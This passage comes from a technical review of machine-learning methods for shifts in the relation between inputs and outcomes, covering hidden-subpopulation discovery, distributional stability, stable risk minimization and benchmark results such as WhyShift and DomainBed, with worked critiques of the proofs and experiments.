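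### A separate test of the same objective

In *On Harmonizing Implicit Subpopulations*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested almost the same idea on larger image datasets. They too look for the split that adds the most information about the label, and for classification their basic objective has the same two parts as IM's. Their method, SHE, adds a term that keeps the groups' predictions different from one another, and uses one network with a separate output for each group. To classify a new image, SHE sums each label's exponentiated scores across the outputs, so it doesn't need to assign the image to a group first.

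They trained on images in which the labelled classes are equally common but hidden types within a class are not. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, SHE found one group of whole apples and bananas and another of cut-up ones. Its accuracy was 64.6%, against 62.5% for ERM. Accuracy on the rarest types rose from 37.1% to 42.1%, with no loss on the most common types. Removing the entropy term, which corresponds to IM's safeguard U, lowered overall accuracy by only about 0.4 points.

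On Waterbirds, Hong and colleagues report a score for how well the discovered groups match the true ones, which the IM experiment lacks. SHE's groups match better than EIIL's. When they used SHE's groups to train for the worst case, accuracy on the worst group was 81.9%, compared with 74.9% for ERM and 91.4% for the same training with the true groups. SHE's groups therefore gave less than half of the improvement over ERM that the true groups gave.

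These results support the objective, but they are only indirect evidence about IM. Hong and colleagues did not run IM, and their network design and extra term may account for part of the gain.

### When the data cannot identify the stable relation

IM's success with the coloured digits depended on more than its objective. A hand calculation shows that two different splits reach the objective's lowest possible value, about −0.693, when labels are evenly divided in each group. One split separates the images by whether their colour matches the label, so colour predicts the label perfectly within each group. The other does the same with shape. IM found the colour split, perhaps because colour is easier for a network to learn. If it had found the shape split, IRM would have discarded shape and kept colour, the opposite of what the test images require.

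This is an instance of the objection that Lin and colleagues, including Cui, raise in *ZIN*. They also prove that a counter-example like theirs exists for any mixture of environments produced by the kind of causal process they study. A natural test for IM would be the version of the digits in which colour is the stable feature, where EIIL failed badly, but Liu and colleagues report no such experiment.

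Their remedy is to build the groups from extra information that meets two conditions. First, no split based on it may change how the invariant features relate to the outcome. Second, for every spurious feature, at least one split must reveal a change in how that feature relates to the outcome. Lin and colleagues prove that a method that freely chooses a weight for each training example can violate the first condition, because it can sort examples by their noise. They name EIIL as an example. IM also learns a free weight for each example, so the same concern applies.

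One of their experiments shows how much the extra information matters. The task is to tell whether a person in a photograph is smiling, and gender is a misleading clue. ERM's worst test accuracy is 47.6%. Their method does no better than ERM with one additional annotation, such as whether the person is young, but reaches 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which had the gender labels, reaches 75.0%. The kind of information also matters. In predicting land cover from satellite data, using location gave an accuracy of 66.1% on a new continent, while using climate gave 62.5%. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to climate being directly informative about land cover.

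The 2023 experiments passed IM's groups to IRM and IGA, which both look for a relation that all groups share. By 2025, Liu and Cui were advising against this approach where mechanisms differ, and recommending extra features or several models instead. For the crop data, the obvious step is to record which crop was grown. Liu and Cui also cite financial applications in which researchers traced the source of a shift and then chose new features that substantially reduced the loss of performance on new data.

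Both approaches can be right, for different datasets. The main simulation was built to contain a stable relation, so a method that searches for one can succeed. No such relation exists in the example of two lines with opposite slopes. The gain measured by IM can be large in either case, so the user needs to know something about how the data arose to choose between the two approaches.

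## What is distributional stability, and does training for it work?

Predictive heterogeneity depends on the best split of the whole dataset. In the stability paper, Liu and colleagues instead look for the single sub-population whose prediction mechanism differs most from the overall one.

### The definition

The user first sets a minimum share α0, between 0 and ½. A distribution Q is a sub-population of the training distribution P if

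P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′, with α ≥ α0,

where Q′ describes the remaining data. With α0 = 0.1, any group that makes up at least a tenth of the data qualifies, whatever its members have in common.

The paper compares mechanisms by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average extra surprise for someone who expects outcomes to follow P when they actually follow Q, and it is 0 if the two agree. Distributional stability (DS) is the largest divergence among all permitted sub-populations:

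DS(Y|X) = sup over Q of E_Q[log(Q(Y|X) / P(Y|X))].

Despite the name, a smaller DS means a more stable relation. Lowering α0 never reduces DS, because it admits more groups. In the invented bank, estate agents are exactly a tenth of the borrowers, so they qualify at α0 = 0.1. Their default rates diverge from the pooled rates by 0.21 nats on average.

If DS were computed over a list of environments instead of all large enough groups, DS = 0 would mean strict invariance, with the same distribution of Y given X in each environment. DRO can search the same groups as DS, but it looks for the one with the highest loss, and a group can have a high loss just because its cases are hard to predict. DS instead compares the group's mechanism with the overall one.

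### A guarantee for new data

DS describes the training data. To connect it to new data, Liu and colleagues assume that the test mechanism is not too far from the training mechanism:

KL(test Y|X, training Y|X) ≤ s(DS).

Here s is an increasing function that is never below its input and approaches 0 as its input does. They call a problem learnable if such a function exists. Some such limit is necessary because no method could work if the mechanism could change in any way.

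Under this assumption, and for a bounded loss, they prove that the gap between test and training loss at the same inputs is, on average, at most of order

√(1 − exp(−s(DS))).

Comparing losses at the same inputs leaves out any effect of an X-shift. The researchers see this as an advantage over DRO, whose guarantee covers only the distributions in its chosen set. But the broader coverage comes from the learnability assumption, which a user can't check without data from the new conditions.

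One step in the proof is wrong, but the result still holds. The proof uses Pinsker's inequality to get a bound of √(KL/2), then replaces it with the expression above. This replacement is invalid once KL exceeds about 1.59, because √(KL/2) is then the larger of the two. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, another standard result, gives the stated bound directly.

### One mechanism can look unstable

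A more serious problem is that DS, by its definition, is vulnerable to noise in the same way as predictive heterogeneity. A few hand calculations, which are not in the paper, show this.

Suppose Y is a fair coin toss, independent of X. The tosses that came up heads make up half the data, so they qualify as a sub-population. In that group the probability of heads is 1 instead of ½, and the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. No group has a larger divergence, so DS = ln 2 even though every toss follows the same mechanism. In general, DS is 0 only if the inputs determine the outcome exactly.

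In the bank example, this can hide a real difference. Defaulters are 16% of all borrowers, so they also qualify at α0 = 0.1. Their divergence is 1.72 nats, about eight times that of the estate agents. A search for the exact maximum would select a group defined by its outcomes rather than an occupation.

When outcomes are continuous, DS is always ln(1/α0), however useful the inputs are, so it carries no information about the data. Continuous here means that no single value of Y has a positive probability given X. One can then select, at each value of X, a slice of outcomes with probability α0. Every outcome in the slice becomes 1/α0 times as likely as before, so the divergence is ln(1/α0). No permitted group can exceed this, because none can make any part of the data more than 1/α0 times as common.

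At α0 = 0.1 this is about 2.30 nats. Since s(DS) is at least DS, the expression in the bound is at least √0.9, or about 0.95. The proof multiplies this expression by twice the largest possible loss. If losses range from 0 to M, the bound is therefore at least about 1.9M, while the gap can never exceed M. Even as α0 approaches ½, the bound stays above 1.4M, so it places no further limit on the gap.

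If a method penalized the exact DS of a continuous outcome during training, the penalty would be the same for every representation of the inputs, so the method would reduce to ERM.

### How stable risk minimization works

Stable risk minimization (SRM) trains a representation Φ(X) and a predictor that uses it. The aim is to minimize

average loss + λ · DS(Y|Φ(X)),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. SRM approximates this by alternating between two steps, which the paper describes as players in a game.

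The "variation explorer" searches for the worst sub-population by giving each of the n training points a weight. The weights sum to 1, and none may exceed 1/(α0·n), so the group can't shrink below the minimum share, α0. With 2,200 points and α0 = 0.1, for example, at least 220 points must have nonzero weight. The explorer fits one simple model to all the data and another to the weighted data, then shifts weight toward points that the second model predicts much better than the first. It then refits the second model and repeats.

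The "stable learner" then updates the main model. Let ∇R_P and ∇R_Q be the gradients of the average loss over all the data and over the worst group, so each shows how the loss changes with the model's parameters. The penalty is

(∇R_Q − ∇R_P) · ∇R_Q.

At the ERM solution ∇R_P is 0, so the penalty is the squared length of ∇R_Q. It is large if a small change to the model would help the group a lot. The paper prints the difference in brackets with its two terms swapped. This is probably a misprint, because it would make the penalty negative at the ERM solution and reward a poor fit to the group.

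SRM avoids the constant ln(1/α0) because it doesn't compute DS exactly. The exact measure allows a group's outcomes to follow any distribution, but SRM describes each group with a simple model, typically a linear one. The score can therefore differ between representations, so training can improve it.

This only partly solves the problem, because a simple model can still predict heads every time. In the example Y = X + e with standard normal noise, the tenth of the points with the largest e lie around a line about 1.76 higher than the original, with much less scatter. A linear model with Gaussian noise, fitted to this group, gives a divergence of about 2.01 nats, close to the exact value of 2.30. SRM's search can therefore still pick out a sub-population that reflects only noise.

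### The experiments

The regression simulation has five stable features and five others, one of them spurious. The spurious feature rises with the outcome in 2,000 training points and falls as the outcome rises in the other 200. As in the IM simulation, r describes this relation. It is 1.9 for the majority in the main comparison and −1.1 for the minority. In the six test sets, r ranges from −1.9 to −2.9, so this is a harder test than the IM simulation because the reversed relation is much stronger than in the training minority.

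In the classification simulation, a spurious attribute agrees with the label for 90% of the examples in one half of the training data and 75% in the other half (r2 = 0.75). In the test data, it always disagrees with the label. The stable signal consists of d noisy features, and the spurious attribute is represented by d less noisy ones.

| Method | Regression, mean error | Classification accuracy, d = 5 | Classification accuracy, d = 10 |
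|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.155 | 0.388 | 0.573 |
| DRO | 1.973 | 0.452 | 0.611 |
| EIIL | 2.043 | 0.544 | 0.451 |
| IRM with true labels | 1.782 | 0.467 | 0.529 |
| KerHRM | 1.658 | 0.636 | 0.659 |
| SRM | 1.323 | 0.716 | 0.684 |

SRM has the best average in every column. Its lead over KerHRM is less certain because KerHRM's results vary a lot. At d = 5, the reported spread in accuracy is 0.182 for KerHRM and 0.066 for SRM. Given the stated noise levels, an ideal classifier that used only the stable features would reach an accuracy of about 0.90 at d = 5 and 0.97 at d = 10, well above SRM. SRM gets slightly worse as the stable signal becomes stronger.

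The researchers tested SRM with information that a user wouldn't have. They set α0 close to the true minority share, at 0.1 in the regression (true share 0.09) and 0.15 in the classification (about 0.17). Accuracy stayed high when they varied α0 from 0.05 to 0.17 in the classification task, so an approximate guess may be enough. But they also compared performance on the two known sub-populations in the validation data, which requires group labels that real datasets with hidden groups lack. KerHRM had a similar advantage, because they gave it the true number of clusters.

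The third experiment uses US census data to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 people in Massachusetts and tested on the 49 other states. They report that SRM had the best average accuracy and F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms), and that its accuracy varied less among states. The results appear only in charts, so it is hard to judge how large the advantage is. The comparison uses HRM instead of KerHRM, which was too slow for the full dataset of 1.4 million people, and includes no tree-based models, which are usually strong on tabular data.

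The researchers acknowledge that they have not analysed whether SRM converges or how its approximations affect the error on new data. They also describe their experiments as small, which they attribute to a shortage of large datasets with Y|X-shifts. They argue that standard image benchmarks mostly contain X-shifts and are a poor test of methods like theirs.

### The record of robust training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, the best-known of those image benchmarks, in 2020 and used it to run the same tests on 14 algorithms across seven datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes earlier gains largely to inconsistent evaluation. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and each style in turn serves as the test set. ERM averaged 85.5% accuracy on PACS, GroupDRO 84.4% and IRM 83.5%, according to figures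 collected in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026).

Later methods have done somewhat better. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM scores 83.8% on PACS, IRM 81.1%, and several newer methods between 85% and 86.4%. But the training set-up can matter as much as the method. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its own method leads by at least two points on PACS when the image encoder stays fixed. When the whole network is trained and photographs are the test style, the method scores 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

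*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares IRM, which trains for invariance, with ERM on text in which a cue involving actors is linked to the label. When the link reverses in the test data, IRM's accuracy is 67.1% and ERM's is 57.4%. When the link holds, IRM scores 72.6% and ERM 87.0%. Without the cue, ERM is still ahead, by 75.9% to 71.6%. IRM is therefore the better choice only if a reversal is likely enough.

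Cui's group helped build WhyShift, a benchmark for tabular data of the kind called for in the SRM paper. The 169 pairs of training and target data in the 2023 tutorial come from WhyShift. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested 22 methods with more than 86,000 configurations. The seven selected settings included moves from California to Puerto Rico and from New York taxis to Bogotá taxis. The ranking of methods varied by setting. DRO was competitive in three settings and fell behind in the rest. Tree-based models were competitive in six, but they lost as much accuracy between source and target as other methods, so their advantage probably came from fitting the source data better.

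Better information about the target helped more. DRO and tree models both improved when the researchers tuned them on a small sample of target data. The researchers also noticed that an income model trained in California was least reliable in Puerto Rico for educated people in professions where language matters, so they added a column for English proficiency, a real counterpart to the bank's missing occupation column. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.8% to 79.7%. The same column made no significant difference in South Dakota, which shows that the right column to add depends on where the model will be used.

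WhyShift's DRO methods used neural networks, which may have put them at a disadvantage against tree-based models. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the retitled paper as revised in August 2025, examined this and extended the comparison to 45 methods and 172 pairs. Robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. Model type and tuning had more effect than the set of distributions that DRO guarded against.

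Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) report results more favourable to robust training in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. They start from TabPFN, a model pretrained on many synthetic tables. They cluster the training examples within each outcome class, then adjust 0.016% of the model's parameters to improve performance on the worst cluster. Over five datasets, accuracy on the worst group averages 72.6%, against 46.0% for XGBoost (a popular tree-based method), 47.9% for unadjusted TabPFN and 38.8% for EIIL. On income data, with training in one state and testing in another, a variant of their method reaches 71.9%, against 64.3% for XGBoost.

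These groups combine an attribute such as sex with the outcome. An ordinary model tends to underpredict a rare outcome, which alone produces low accuracy in some groups. Part of the gain may therefore come from predicting the rare outcome more often, without capturing different mechanisms any better. Still, the results show that robust training with inferred groups can help if the goal is worst-group accuracy.

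SRM is not among WhyShift's 22 methods or in Kim and colleagues' comparison. The SRM paper cites WhyShift but doesn't use its test settings, so we don't know how SRM would compare with a well-tuned tree model under a real Y|X-shift.

### Measuring the stability of a finished model

Cui and Liu also worked with Jose Blanchet and Jiajin Li of Stanford on *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet et al., 2024), which measures the stability of a finished model and doesn't require a new training method. The measure is the smallest change in the data that would make the model's average loss reach a set level r. A larger value means a more stable model.

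The data can change through reweighting or corruption, while the labels stay fixed. Reweighting changes how much a point counts, from 1 to w, at a cost of θ2·(w log w − w + 1) in the version that uses KL divergence. Corruption changes a point's inputs, at a cost of θ1·w times the squared distance moved. An infinite θ2 rules out reweighting, and an infinite θ1 rules out corruption. The criterion is the lowest average cost of reaching r, which the researchers compute by solving an equivalent problem with far fewer unknowns.

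Cui and his coauthors compared three ways of training neural networks to predict income in California. Adversarial training, which prepares a model for altered inputs, was the most stable under corruption. A method that gives more weight to high-loss examples was the most stable under reweighting. Both were more stable than empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes average loss on the training data. The stability criterion thus ranked the methods as their designs would suggest, but this doesn't show that the criterion predicts how a model will perform in another state.

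The criterion also can't replace a search for hidden groups. Suppose that only reweighting is possible and the loss is simply the error rate. A short calculation shows that raising the error rate from p to r then costs

θ2 · [r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))].

This score depends on the model only through p, so two models with the same error rate get the same score, even if one spreads its errors evenly and the other concentrates them in a hidden minority.

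Another version of the criterion lets the inputs change in only one column, which shows how sensitive a model is to that feature. In the income task, both a neural network and a logistic regression were notably sensitive to the column that marks a person as American Indian. The neural network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. Adversarial training on the American Indian column raised this lowest accuracy more than adversarial training on all the racial columns did. Blanchet and colleagues found the same pattern when predicting public health insurance. Unlike the fairness example for IM, these experiments measure the effect of an intervention on a known group.
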